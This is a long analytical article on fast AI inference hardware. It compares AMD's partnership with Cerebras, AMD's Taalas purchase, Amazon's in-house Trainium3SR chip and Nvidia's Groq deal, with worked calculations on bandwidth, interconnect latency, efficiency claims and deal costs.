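AMD might not want to divert much effort to fast decode because, in 2026, it seems to have had more to lose from a late or uncompetitive GPU than from the lack of a decode chip. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD's data-centre business took in $8.5 billion in the third quarter. That was about 40 times Cerebras's total revenue of $211 million. This comparison is a poor guide to how large the market for fast inference could become, since Cerebras is only one supplier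 and its sales are growing quickly.

Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, said the deal was a chance to bring its speed "to even more customers". AMD sells to most of the large AI labs and cloud companies, so an introduction from AMD could be valuable to Cerebras, a much smaller supplier. Choi said she expected the two companies to start selling jointly before the end of the year.

AMD also gains a buyer for Helios, since Cerebras will presumably pay for the racks it installs, but the benefit is probably small. Cerebras expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million for all of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). AMD's data-centre business takes in that much in about ten days. If one Helios rack can serve many wafers, Cerebras won't need many racks. Anthropic, by comparison, has agreed to deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, which means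 thousands of racks.

AMD therefore benefits mostly from what it can tell other customers. A cloud company choosing between Nvidia and AMD might worry that it could later add a fast decode machine to Nvidia's racks but not to AMD's. After July, AMD could at least point to a design that adds one to Helios.

### Progress since July

It is unclear whether the joint service has launched. Neither company appears to have announced a launch, and by early December they had less than a month left to meet their target.

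Helios seems to be on schedule. In late 2025 Su said that AMD would start deploying the first gigawatt of its GPUs for OpenAI in the second half of 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. By July AMD said Helios was in production, and OpenAI expected to bring its first racks online from the fourth quarter. On AMD's 3 November earnings call, Su said AMD had begun shipping the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already had their first Helios racks running, Kovar reports.

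A few working racks fall far short of a gigawatt. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when HPE, Dell, Lenovo, Supermicro and others would start shipping systems. These companies affect the schedule because they sell the finished racks, while AMD supplies the chips and the design, as eWeek explains.

Kovar's account does not list Cerebras among the customers with working racks. AMD's July list of labs and cloud companies choosing Helios didn't name it either, though that list ended with "and others". Cerebras may have its racks and be testing them quietly. Or it may have to wait behind customers that order by the gigawatt, which could make the joint service late even though Helios is on time.

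Cerebras reported its third-quarter results on 12 November. According to 24/7 Wall St., revenue from cloud and other services rose 265% from a year earlier to $142 million, while hardware revenue fell from $97 million to $69 million. Cloud and other services now make up about two-thirds of revenue, up from less than a third. Cerebras also had a new deal with Microsoft (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*).

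The shift towards cloud services helps the partnership in one way, because the joint service depends on Cerebras running its own machines, which is now most of its business. But Cerebras warns investors that its cloud business is at an early stage and depends on finding enough data-centre space and capital, neither of which AMD can do much about from outside.

### A capability or a sales channel?

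The main objection to the partnership is that AMD still has no fast decode machine. It has a new way to sell GPUs and a plan for a service that another company will run. eWeek wrote in July that the design "remains unproven outside company modeling", and no public measurements of the joint system seem to have appeared since.

Suppose Oracle, which already runs Helios racks, wanted to offer very fast agents from its own data centres. Nvidia could sell it an LPX rack to put beside its Vera Rubin racks, but AMD has nothing equivalent to sell. Oracle could buy CS-3 systems directly from Cerebras, which sells them for customers' own premises, but it would then be buying from two suppliers. AMD and Cerebras have announced no packaged product that joins the two machines outside Cerebras's cloud. They did say that the service would be available "initially" through Cerebras Cloud, so such a product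 could come later.

AMD's role is also easier to replace than Cerebras's, since Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs can do the prefill for Cerebras's wafers. A cheaper or more efficient prefill machine from AMD would still win business. But the wafer is the rare part of the system, and the terms the companies have disclosed give AMD no rights to it.

AMD doesn't appear to have answered this objection directly. But on 6 August, two weeks after the Cerebras announcement, AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas, a Toronto startup that makes chips for fast inference. AMD said it would add Taalas's technology to its accelerator plans and develop complete systems that combine it with Instinct GPUs. It didn't mention Cerebras when it announced the purchase. The deal still needs regulatory approval, and in November Su expected it to close by the end of the year.

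Taalas puts a model's weights even closer to the arithmetic than Groq or Cerebras does. It builds them into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory. Its first test chip ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at close to 17,000 tokens per second, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas said the chip was 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, an older GPU, and used a tenth of the power.

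Each Taalas chip can run only the model it was made for, which is a problem because AI labs now replace their best models so often that a chip could be out of date soon after it arrives. Taalas says that a new model requires changes to only two of the chip's more than 100 layers of circuitry, and that it can have a new design ready for the factory in about two months, but manufacturing then takes more time. Taalas's second chip is also for models of only about 20 billion parameters, so a model as large as Kimi would need about 50 chips, and the operator would have to replace them all when the next version came out.

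Taalas's chips would be better suited to drafting for a large model on the GPUs, because a draft model is small enough to fit. It also doesn't have to be completely up to date, since an old one would only slow the answers down. AMD hasn't said it plans to use the chips this way.

The Taalas deal weakens the argument that a partnership lets AMD leave fast decode to someone else, because AMD evidently wants some of this technology for itself and was willing to buy a company to get it. The deal also puts AMD in a stronger position than the Cerebras partnership alone would. AMD can use Cerebras's wafers to compete now for customers who need fast answers from very large models, while its new Toronto team works on a chip that AMD can sell under its own name. However, the Taalas technology has been shown only on a small model, and AMD has given no date for a product that uses it.

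## The case for building the chip in-house: Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out Nvidia's GPUs and also designs its own AI chips. When Amazon wanted faster decode, its own engineers designed an SRAM chip. Amazon unveiled the resulting system, Trainium3SR, on 1 December 2026, the same day Nvidia announced a partnership with Cerebras, as AMD had already done.

### How Trainium3SR works

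The system pairs the new SRAM chip with Trainium3, which Amazon's customers already use for both training and inference. Trainium3 does the prefill and the SRAM chip does the decode, the same division that AMD and Cerebras plan. According to Dolejš's *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*, Amazon describes the system as two chips, one high-speed network and one software kit. Amazon says this combination lets it optimise inference in ways that separate components would not allow, which is also Nvidia's argument for owning both machines.

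Trainium3 needs more help with decode than Nvidia's GPUs do. AWS lists the chip's memory bandwidth at 4.9 terabytes (TB) per second, less than a quarter of a Rubin GPU's. The largest Trainium3 system, a 144-chip UltraServer, has the same 20.7 TB of HBM as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack but less than half the bandwidth.

Amazon demonstrated the system with Ergo, its new mixture-of-experts model, which is a good example of why HBM becomes a limit in a busy data centre. Each layer has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight of them for each token, plus one that processes every token, Xie and colleagues report. A server with a single user reads only the experts that user's token needs. With many users, the tokens in a batch need different experts. If 100 people are waiting for a token and the choices are independent, the chance that nobody needs a particular expert is:

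(1 − 8/256)^100 ≈ 4%

The server therefore has to read about 96% of the experts to write one token for each person, and most of the saving in bandwidth disappears. Trainium3 can use weights stored at half a byte each, which would bring Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters to about 550 GB. For a full UltraServer, that gives a ceiling for each user of roughly:

706,000 GB per second ÷ 550 GB per token ≈ 1,280 tokens per second

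KV caches and delays between chips would lower this limit further. Amazon's peak figure of 2,200 tokens per second for Ergo with the SRAM chip is above the limit, so an UltraServer could match it only by serving fewer people at a time. SRAM machines don't have this trade-off. Groq's and Cerebras's hardware can read its entire memory in two or three microseconds, so it makes little difference whether a batch needs a few experts or nearly all of them.

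If the SRAM chips do all of the decode, they still have to hold the whole model, so Amazon needs about as much SRAM for Ergo as anyone else would. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would fill more than four of Nvidia's LPX racks, or thirteen Cerebras wafers. Amazon had not disclosed all the details of its chip when Xie and colleagues wrote about it on 4 December, and the accounts by Dotson and Dolejš don't give its capacity.

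Ergo's design reduces the space that conversations take up. In three out of four layers, attention covers only a window of recent tokens, so the cache for those layers stops growing once the window is full. The remaining layers cache the whole conversation. A very long conversation therefore needs only a little more than a quarter of the space it would take if every layer cached all of it.

### What customers can get

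Trainium3SR is in limited preview, and Amazon plans to add capacity over the next few months. Customers with access use it through a "Turbo mode" for Ergo, and Amazon has not yet announced a price for that mode, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System* (2026). For now the system speeds up only Ergo, but Amazon plans to adapt other models to it, including models from its partners, and offer them through Bedrock, the AWS service for running AI models.

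Amazon also wants to sell Trainium hardware to companies that will run it outside AWS. It had good reason not to do this before, because a customer who rents a chip in the cloud usually also pays for storage, security and networking (Ferra.ru, *Amazon попытается стать конкурентом Nvidia в сфере ИИ-ускорителей*, 2026). In June, Peter DeSantis, whose division includes Amazon's chip designers, said that talks with possible buyers were at an early stage. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, confirmed the plan on the third-quarter earnings call and described it as a multibillion-dollar business, with sales starting in late 2027 (TechSpot, *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*, 2026).

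Xie and colleagues report that Jassy was talking about Trainium3. It is unclear whether buyers will be able to get the SRAM chip with it. If they can, Amazon will have a complete system to put in other companies' data centres, as Nvidia does with Vera Rubin and the LPX. AMD can't yet offer one. Amazon expects to launch Trainium4 in the second half of 2027, so Trainium3 may be close to being replaced when the first outside customers receive it late that year.

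### Why Amazon would build its own

A company that designs its own chip doesn't have to buy a startup or pay another chip company's profit margin on every unit. Xie and colleagues quote the old line from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, "your margin is my opportunity", and think those margins are a huge opening for Amazon.

Some evidence suggests that Amazon can design chips well enough to benefit from building in-house. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 roughly matched Nvidia's GB300, and sometimes beat it, on the cost of generating tokens. It attributes this partly to Amazon's cheap supply chain and partly to the chip's design. This makes Amazon a credible chip designer, but it is little evidence of how economical the SRAM chip will be, because the comparison didn't include that chip and the GB300 is a generation older than Vera Rubin.

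Building chips in-house also protects a company from changes at a supplier. A cloud company that had based its plans on Groq's chips in 2025 would have seen much of the design team leave for Nvidia at the end of the year. Amazon employs its own chip designers and can decide when to produce the next version and who gets the first units.

Amazon can also design its chips and models together. Ergo has some features that make decode easier. For example, its feed-forward networks use squared ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and squares the rest. Each expert needs one fewer table of weights than in most comparable models, and a chip can skip some of the work wherever the result is zero. Xie and colleagues say that no other leading open model uses this function.

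But these features would help on Nvidia's or Cerebras's hardware too, and there is no clear sign that Amazon chose them with its SRAM chip in mind. Xie and colleagues call Ergo's architecture "very conservative" and see no innovation in it more recent than DeepSeek R1, from January 2025. Amazon seems to have taken a fairly standard model and made it run fast, though it may well design a later model around the chip.

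The strongest argument for building is probably that Amazon already has a use for the chip. It can install the chip in its own data centres, run its own model on it and offer the result to existing Bedrock users. A startup with a new processor has to persuade somebody to try it, and AMD has to persuade cloud companies to install its chips. Amazon also knows which companies to approach next, because Trainium's existing customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Uber.

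Ergo's open weights make the chip more useful to Amazon. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model, Faster Chip* (2026) notes that such models are cheaper than closed ones. Other cloud companies can therefore offer Ergo too, probably at a similar price, but for now they can't offer it on Amazon's SRAM chip. This gives customers a reason to run a free model on AWS.

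### Why few companies could do the same

Amazon began working on chips in 2015, when it bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip startup, according to the newsletter UncoverAlpha (2025). Annapurna's engineers later designed Amazon's Graviton CPUs, its Nitro networking and security chips, and Trainium. Still, The Information's *Amazon Chases Google’s TPU Momentum With a Fast Inference Chip* described AWS as having lagged in AI chips.

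Amazon's SRAM chip arrived a little over eleven months after Nvidia's deal with Groq. Designing a chip usually takes longer than that, so Amazon had probably started before the deal. A company that decided to build its own chip only after seeing what Nvidia paid would most likely still be waiting for its first samples.

The builder also needs to use a lot of chips, because most of the design cost is the same whether it makes ten thousand or a million. Dolejš reports that Amazon's chip business passed $25 billion in annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and was still growing by triple-digit percentages in the third. That is about 26 times the revenue Cerebras expects for the year. Much of Amazon's chip revenue comes from general-purpose CPUs and networking chips, but it pays for engineers, design tools and manufacturing contracts that an SRAM chip also needs.

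AI might lower this barrier. For one part of Trainium4, Amazon had teams of AI agents run hundreds of design experiments at once, with automatic checks that each design worked. The agents finished a job in about a week that had taken engineers months, and the resulting circuit was nearly 30% more power-efficient. If other companies can get similar results, more of them will be able to afford their own chips. However, a circuit is only a small part of a processor, and factories still need months to make each processor. Agents could also help with the network and compiler that an SRAM system needs, but Amazon's example isn't evidence of that.

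Even when it designs its own chips, Amazon still depends on other companies for HBM and for manufacturing, since it has no chip factories. Amazon says it is designing Trainium4 to support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for fast connections between chips, so that Trainium and GPU servers can share the same type of rack. EconoTimes reports that AWS also made Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems generally available on 1 December, the same day it showed its own alternative for fast decode.

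### Was Cerebras a bridge?

Amazon has also partnered with Cerebras. The two companies signed a commercial agreement in June 2026, less than six months before Amazon unveiled Trainium3SR. An Amazon affiliate received a warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 2,696,678 Cerebras shares at a fixed price of $100 each.

That price was below Cerebras's May listing price of $185. At $185, the full warrant would have let Amazon buy about $499 million of shares for about $270 million, a gain of $229 million. Companies often grant warrants like this to large customers, and often release the shares in stages as the customer buys more. They work much like volume discounts, except that the supplier provides the discount in shares, which leaves its existing shareholders with a smaller stake in the company.

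The timing suggests that Amazon wanted something to offer until its own chip was ready. Its engineers must have been well into developing the SRAM chip by June, since Xie and colleagues described the system to their subscribers in early October. Amazon's joint service with Cerebras is also designed much like Trainium3SR, except that Trainium passes the KV cache to a Cerebras wafer instead of Amazon's own chip. Software that Amazon wrote to move caches out of Trainium quickly would probably be useful for both, in which case the partnership let Amazon try out half of its own design with Cerebras's decode hardware.

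Other evidence points to a longer relationship. Amazon doesn't appear to have called the agreement temporary or said it will stop using Cerebras's wafers. It has little capacity of its own so far, and it has sold Nvidia's GPUs beside Trainium for years without dropping either. The warrant also gives Amazon a small financial reason to want Cerebras to do well. But a gain of $229 million, about what Amazon's chip business takes in every three or four days, is unlikely to influence Amazon's plans for its own chips.

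The agreement therefore looks more like insurance than a stopgap. If the SRAM chip had been late or disappointing, Amazon would still have had a fast service to sell, and now that the chip works, it can offer both. If Amazon keeps ordering wafers once it has plenty of its own chips, it must think the wafers do something its chip can't, or that customers want the choice.

### Could AMD build one too?

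AMD doesn't appear to have announced an SRAM decode chip of its own design. It has the engineers and the money to develop one, but it has no large cloud or leading AI model, so it would have to find buyers for the chip. Some of the most obvious candidates already design their own processors, including Google, whose TPUs did about as well as Trainium3 in the comparison by Chen and colleagues.

AMD would also be starting late. A chip it began after the Groq deal might not reach customers until about 2028, when Nvidia would probably have a newer generation of LPUs. The Taalas purchase gives AMD a team that has already produced a working chip, though one based on a different principle. Amazon's in-house chip design also began with the purchase of a startup, so the distinction between buying and building may matter less than how long a company is willing to keep investing after the deal.

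## Do two companies' machines work together as well as one company's?

Nvidia and Amazon both argue that fast decode works best when one company designs the whole system. AMD's partnership with Cerebras and Nvidia's own deal with Cerebras are based on the assumption that two companies can do it about as well. Which is right depends mostly on how often the two machines have to exchange data. They exchange it once per turn when prefill and decode are split between them, but more than a hundred times per token when attention and FFN are split.

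### The same data in one piece or in 610,000

For Kimi, the trillion-parameter model, a conversation of 100,000 tokens has a KV cache of about 7 GB. In a prefill-decode split, the GPUs send that cache to the decode machine once per turn. A fast Ethernet link carries about 50 GB per second:

7 GB ÷ 50 GB per second = 0.14 seconds

An answer of 5,000 tokens takes five seconds to generate at 1,000 tokens per second, so the transfer, at about a seventh of a second, adds less than 3%. If a poor connection between two companies' machines doubled the transfer time, the user would wait another seventh of a second.

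The attention-FFN split is much less forgiving. In each of Kimi's 61 layers, the token's intermediate result has to travel from the GPUs to the SRAM machine and back, which makes 122 crossings per token. At 1,000 tokens per second, the system has 1,000 microseconds for each token:

1,000 microseconds ÷ 122 crossings ≈ 8 microseconds per crossing

The calculations have to fit into those 8 microseconds too. Over a 5,000-token answer, the machines make 610,000 crossings of about 14 kilobytes each. The total is 8.7 GB, only slightly more than the cache in the first example. So for a single user, the attention-FFN split needs little extra bandwidth but a connection with a very short delay. The table shows how that delay would limit a model of Kimi's shape if the calculations took no time.

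| Delay per crossing | Time lost per token | Highest possible speed for one user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 microsecond | 122 microseconds | about 8,200 tokens/s |
| 2 microseconds | 244 microseconds | about 4,100 tokens/s |
| 5 microseconds | 610 microseconds | about 1,640 tokens/s |
| 10 microseconds | 1,220 microseconds | about 820 tokens/s |

Standard networks can already be fast. Chieng (2026), in *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, puts the delay between two wafers at roughly 2 microseconds over Ethernet. That link connects two Cerebras machines, and a link between two companies' machines might be somewhat slower, but even a 5-microsecond delay would allow 1,000 tokens per second.

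Making every crossing that fast is harder. Suppose 1% of crossings run into other traffic and take 50 microseconds. With 122 crossings per token, about 70% of tokens would be delayed at least once. Nvidia similarly argues that small variations in timing average out in large batches but become visible to the user in small ones. Groq's compiler prevents these variations between LPUs by planning every transfer in advance. It can't do the same for the GPUs, whose timing varies, so even Nvidia has to deal with some unpredictability between its two racks.

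Joint design should still help with this split. A company that makes both machines can change the software on either side to remove a delay, and it can specify that the racks stand next to each other. If the racks were 100 metres apart, light would take about half a microsecond for each trip through the fibre, which would add 61 microseconds per token. Two companies could do the same, but they would have to work together very closely.

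Newer models may make the problem easier. According to NVIDIA, the racks need to exchange data only once per full-attention layer, one that looks back over the whole conversation. Kimi K3, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, has only 24 such layers. The other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a small, fixed-size summary instead of a growing cache, so the SRAM machine could presumably run them alone. That would reduce the crossings to 48 per token and allow about 21 microseconds for each. If other developers build their models this way, owning both machines will matter less.

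Cerebras prefers to avoid the issue. In *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, Talpade (2026) calls the prefill-decode split "uniquely advantageous" for highly interactive inference and rates it faster than the attention-FFN split. Talpade works for Cerebras, whose wafers have enough memory to hold whole layers and their caches. Nvidia has more reason to favor the attention-FFN split, because it has GPUs to sell and its LPUs have little room for caches. The arithmetic supports Cerebras's position on the delay between machines, but an operator who follows its advice has to buy enough SRAM for every user's cache.

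### How Dynamo and KVPortal pass on the cache

In the system that Nvidia and Cerebras announced on 1 December, Nvidia's Dynamo software schedules the work and Cerebras's KVPortal moves the cache, as Peddie (2026), in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, explains. A request goes through four steps:

1. Dynamo sends the prompt to a group of GPUs in a GB300 NVL72 rack, the generation before Vera Rubin.
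2. The GPUs process the prompt and build the KV cache in their own memory.
3. KVPortal, which runs on the GPUs, sends the cache over Ethernet by remote direct memory access (RDMA). This technique lets one machine write straight into another's memory, without the delay of passing the data through both operating systems.
4. The CS-3 systems write the answer.

GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) warns that a congested link or a busy group of decode machines could cancel part of the time saved. But the operator can add GPUs or wafers separately to suit the traffic, which would be impossible if every machine did both jobs. GeekRadar also cites DistServe, a 2024 study in which separating the two phases helped a service start its answers promptly and generate them quickly.

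Cerebras designed its side to work with other companies' machines. According to Talpade, a partner can take a complete package from Cerebras, in which open-source programs such as vLLM run the prefill, or take only the decode software and KVPortal and supply the rest itself. The second option includes a mock decode machine, so engineers can test their software without a wafer. Amazon Web Services, Fireworks AI, Gimlet Labs and General Compute have early access.

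This is good evidence that prefill and decode can be split between chips from different companies. AMD's GPUs do the prefill for Cerebras's wafers, and Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs fill the same role in other versions of the design. Each company has to agree with Cerebras on how to transfer the cache, but none has to redesign its chip.

Engineers can also overlap much of the transfer with prefill. Luu's *Disaggregated Inference, Part 2* describes layer-wise streaming, which the serving system Mooncake uses. The GPUs send each layer's part of the cache as soon as it is ready, while they work on the next layer. If the link keeps up, only the last layer's part remains to be sent when prefill ends. For the 7 GB cache, that part is about 115 MB and takes about 2 milliseconds to send.

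Agents make the transfer more complicated, because a session can have hundreds of turns. If the wafers keep the old cache between turns, the GPUs have to send only the new part, which takes about 3 milliseconds for a turn that adds 2,000 tokens. But the old cache then takes up scarce SRAM while the agent waits for a tool to finish. If the operator clears it to make space for another user, the GPUs have to send all 7 GB again. Sending 7 GB on each of 200 turns would take 28 seconds in total. That delay is noticeable, but an operator with a single supplier would face it too.

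Some requests aren't worth splitting between two machines. In its own tests, Modular, which makes inference software, found that splitting the work lowered performance by 20-30% when the workload was too small or the GPUs were badly tuned for it. It also found that the decode machine can often process a short prompt faster by itself. A good scheduler would therefore keep some of the prefill on the wafers.

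### The speeds so far

Most published speeds come from systems whose hardware one company designed, and most come from the companies themselves. These are the main ones:

| System | Model and test | Tokens per second for one user | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B, 100,000-token prompts | 3,431 (median) | Artificial Analysis |
| Groq 3 LPX | Gemma 4 31B, coding questions | 4,767 (median) | Nvidia |
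| Cerebras | Gemma 4 31B, prompt length not stated | 1,851 | Artificial Analysis, according to Cerebras |
| Cerebras | GPT-5.6 Sol | up to 750 | Cerebras |
| Trainium3 alone | Ergo | 400 | Amazon |
| Trainium3SR | Ergo | up to 2,200 | Amazon |

Gemma 4 allows the closest comparison, because both Nvidia and Cerebras have run it. In June, Cerebras (2026) reported running it 35 times as fast as a typical GPU service. Nvidia's LPX ran it about 1.9 times as fast as Cerebras did.

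So an LPX rack is probably faster than Cerebras's wafers for a single user of a small model, but the size of the lead is uncertain. Artificial Analysis tested the LPX on Nvidia's own system, whereas Cerebras was offering Gemma to the public. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes its standard tests of such public services, which it repeats every six hours while sending several requests at once. Other customers may have been using the Cerebras service during those tests. Cerebras also didn't say how many wafers it used. Gemma could fit on one or two, while an LPX rack has nearly three times the memory of one wafer.

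The choice of questions also affects measured speed. In Nvidia's own coding test, the same model on the LPX ran 39% faster than in the Artificial Analysis test. Code is more predictable than most text, so a system that guesses several tokens ahead could get more of them right. The change of test material alone accounts for a good part of the speed difference that readers might otherwise attribute to the hardware.

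The Cerebras figure is hard to check now because Cerebras offered Gemma only as a public preview for a limited time. In an August listing from Artificial Analysis, SambaNova was the fastest of eleven services for Gemma, at 488 tokens per second, which suggests that the preview had ended.

Cerebras has published more evidence than Nvidia for larger models. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports up to 750 tokens per second for one of OpenAI's frontier models, in a service that OpenAI has opened to selected customers. Er works for Cerebras, and the typical speed could be much lower than this maximum. But for very large models on the LPX, Nvidia has published only a projection, based on a version of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS enlarged to 2 trillion parameters. Nvidia most needs to confirm this result with a measurement, because it covers the system in which owning both machines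 should help most.

Amazon's two figures aren't comparable with Gemma's because Ergo is a far larger model, so its 2,200 tokens per second may well be the more impressive result. Even the 400 tokens per second it reaches on Trainium3 alone is fast for a model of its size, since Dotson reports that models of similar capacity generally run at less than half that speed.

### What the fivefold claim means

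AMD and Cerebras's July figure for Kimi, a modelled gain of up to five times as many tokens per second per watt, is about efficiency, not speed. Users get answers at about the same speed as from wafers alone, but the operator can serve more users with the same electricity.

On 14 November, Cerebras switched its shared service for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, from wafers alone to AMD GPUs and wafers together. Measured throughput per megawatt rose fivefold, and Talpade reports no loss in the speed of the answers. The joint design is now in production, at least for one model, so eWeek's July description of it as unproven outside company modelling is out of date.

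However, Cerebras's chart covers only about four hours of one day and compares the service before and after the switch, so a change in what customers were asking for could have affected the result. The company published no absolute numbers, so outsiders can't calculate how many tokens each megawatt produced. Talpade names AMD's Instinct GPUs but not Helios, so it is unclear whether the test used the new racks. GPT-OSS-120B is also only about an eighth of Kimi's size, and its weights would fit on two wafers, whereas Kimi needs twelve. The measurement is strong evidence that the two companies' machines can work together, but weaker evidence for the trillion-parameter case that AMD and Cerebras modelled.

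A fivefold gain means that the wafers had been spending most of their time on prefill. Suppose a wafer spends a share *p* of its time on prompts and the rest on answers. If another machine takes over all the prompts, and its power use is ignored, output per watt rises by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − p)

To get a factor of five, *p* has to be 80%. The GPUs also use power, so the true share would have to be higher. It would have to be 84% if they draw a quarter as much as the wafers, and 90% if they draw the same amount.

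Such a high share is possible, but it depends on what users ask for. Suppose a wafer reads prompt tokens ten times as fast as it writes answer tokens. If we again ignore the GPUs' power, a fivefold gain would require 40 new prompt tokens for every answer token. A service that summarises long documents could easily reach that ratio. With only five new prompt tokens for every answer token, the gain would be 1.5-fold.

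The model doesn't account for the delay that a long prompt can cause to other users' answers when one machine does both jobs. To keep those answers fast, the operator of a wafers-only system may have to accept fewer users than the wafers could otherwise handle. Moving prefill elsewhere removes that problem, so the wafers may have spent somewhat less than 80% of their time on prompts.

Much of the gain may not be due to AMD, because Cerebras had already given the same figure for another partner. In *The GPU Is Being Split in Half* (March 2026), Cerebras expected five times the token throughput with Amazon's Trainium doing the prefill. The gain should vary a lot with the workload, so it is a little suspicious that the same figure appears three times for different models and machines, and Cerebras may simply be rounding to a convenient number. Still, the repetition suggests that most of the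 gain comes from relieving the wafers of prefill, and that any efficient prefill machine could provide it. That is good for Cerebras but less so for AMD, which would like customers to think that Helios makes the difference.

More importantly, the fivefold figure compares the joint system with Cerebras's own hardware doing a job it does badly. If a wafers-only system produces one unit of output per watt, the joint system produces five. An LPX with Vera Rubin might produce three or eight at the same speed, and the fivefold figure doesn't show which. Nvidia's claim of up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt has the same weakness. It compares the new racks with the GB200, an older Nvidia GPU rack, at 400 tokens per second per user. A GPU rack can serve few people at once at that speed, so almost any SRAM machine would look very good beside it.

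### What a fair comparison would require

No published test appears to compare Nvidia's combined racks with AMD's GPUs paired with Cerebras's wafers. The companies' own figures use different models and baselines, and some are speeds while others are efficiency ratios. AMD and Cerebras gave no performance results for their joint system when they announced it. The LPX is so new that an outside tester would probably need Nvidia's help to get access to one.

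An independent benchmark could fill the gap. InferenceX, which Chen and colleagues used for Trainium3, already compares chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia on the cost of generating tokens. To compare the two routes, a tester would have to run the same trillion-parameter model on both systems at the same numerical precision. The test would have to replay a recording of real agent sessions, so that both systems face the same prompts and the same pauses between turns. The power figure would have to include every rack involved, because an SRAM machine looks far more efficient when the GPUs beside it are left out.

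The tester should then measure output per megawatt at several speeds, perhaps 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens per second per user, because which system is better may depend on the speed. The wait for the first token matters too, since the extra transfer would lengthen it. Reporting the slowest 5% of answers as well as the median would be useful, because a poor connection between two companies' machines might cause only occasional delays.

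Even this experiment would mix up the quality of the decode chip with the benefit of having a single designer. A second experiment could separate them. Nvidia describes both a prefill-decode split and an attention-FFN split for the LPX. Running the same large model both ways on the same racks would show how much Nvidia gains from the arrangement that relies most on joint design. If the difference were small, the case for owning both machines would have to rest on price, convenience or control.

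Cerebras can now connect its wafers to AMD's or Nvidia's GPUs through the same KVPortal software, so a similar test of the two pairs would show how much the choice of GPU matters for prefill. Nvidia and Cerebras are also exploring NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, for future systems. If it cuts the delay between a GPU and a wafer to a microsecond or two, with little variation, an attention-FFN split between two companies' machines might also become practical.

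## What each route costs and who carries the cost

Nvidia and Groq did not publish a price when they announced their deal. Alex Davis, the head of an investment firm that had put money into Groq, gave CNBC the $20 billion figure in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia to license technology from inference chip startup Groq* (2025).

Nvidia's audited accounts for the year to 25 January 2026 give a lower total of $17 billion. Nvidia paid $13.0 billion when the deal closed and had to pay another $4 billion, including interest, within a year.

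### The missing $3 billion

Neither company appears to have explained the difference. Part of it could be shares for the Groq staff who moved to Nvidia. If employees get those shares only if they stay, accounting rules generally treat the shares as pay for future work, so they appear in later years' staff costs and not in the purchase price. domain-b's *Nvidia strikes $20 billion “acqui-hire” deal for Groq to dominate AI inference* describes the package as "cash and stock incentives", but it is a second-hand account, and TrendForce described the payment as cash.

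Nvidia's share awards are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Nvidia granted its employees awards worth about $8.0 billion in the three months to April 2026, based on figures in its *Form 10-Q* (2026), compared with $9.4 billion in the whole previous year. Large grants to Groq's staff would help explain the increase, but so would a yearly round of awards that falls in that quarter, and the totals cover the whole company. Davis may also have rounded up, or counted something that Nvidia didn't. The calculations below use $17 billion, the amount Nvidia has confirmed.

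### What the money bought

Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price as developed technology, meaning Groq's existing chip design and software. It gave this technology a useful life of five years, for an expense of about $500 million a year. It recorded another $14.4 billion as goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the assets it can list separately, and attributed this mainly to the workforce and to future development of the licensed technology.

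About 85% of the price was therefore for people and their future work. This is a very large amount of goodwill even for Nvidia, which a year earlier had only $5.2 billion of goodwill from all its previous acquisitions, including Mellanox.

Goodwill is the part of the price left over after accountants have valued everything else. It always includes the workforce, because accounting rules don't let a buyer list a workforce as a separate asset. It would also include anything Nvidia was willing to pay to get a product sooner or to keep Groq's engineers away from a competitor.

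The goodwill is also tax-deductible. American companies generally deduct goodwill of this kind over 15 years, so at the 21% federal rate Nvidia would save about $3 billion in tax over that period. A buyer of a startup's shares usually gets no such deduction, so the licence-and-hire structure may have made the deal noticeably cheaper for Nvidia than an ordinary acquisition at the same price.

The $2.5 billion figure is Nvidia's estimate of what it would cost to recreate the technology as it stood in December 2025. Building the same product would probably cost a rival more. The rival would first have to find engineers who could do the work, and they would probably try some approaches that Groq's team had already found didn't work. It would also need to design a rack, connect it to GPUs and wait for the factory to make the chips.

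Cerebras's accounts also indicate what building costs. The company started in 2015 and had accumulated losses of $905 million by the end of 2025, as Cerebras (2026) reported with its second-quarter results. Without a one-off accounting gain of $363 million in 2025, the total would have been about $1.3 billion. Cerebras spent more than that on its technology, because its sales paid for some of the work. Even so, both figures suggest that developing a working SRAM machine takes many years and costs a few billion dollars at most.

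Amazon doesn't appear to have published what it spent on its own SRAM chip. If the cost was in the same range, building was much cheaper than buying for a company that already had the designers and could wait. Nvidia paid several times as much and had a product in full production eight months later.

### How much Nvidia has to sell

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 75% in the quarter to April 2026. At that margin, earning back the price takes:

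$17 billion ÷ 0.75 ≈ $22.7 billion of extra sales

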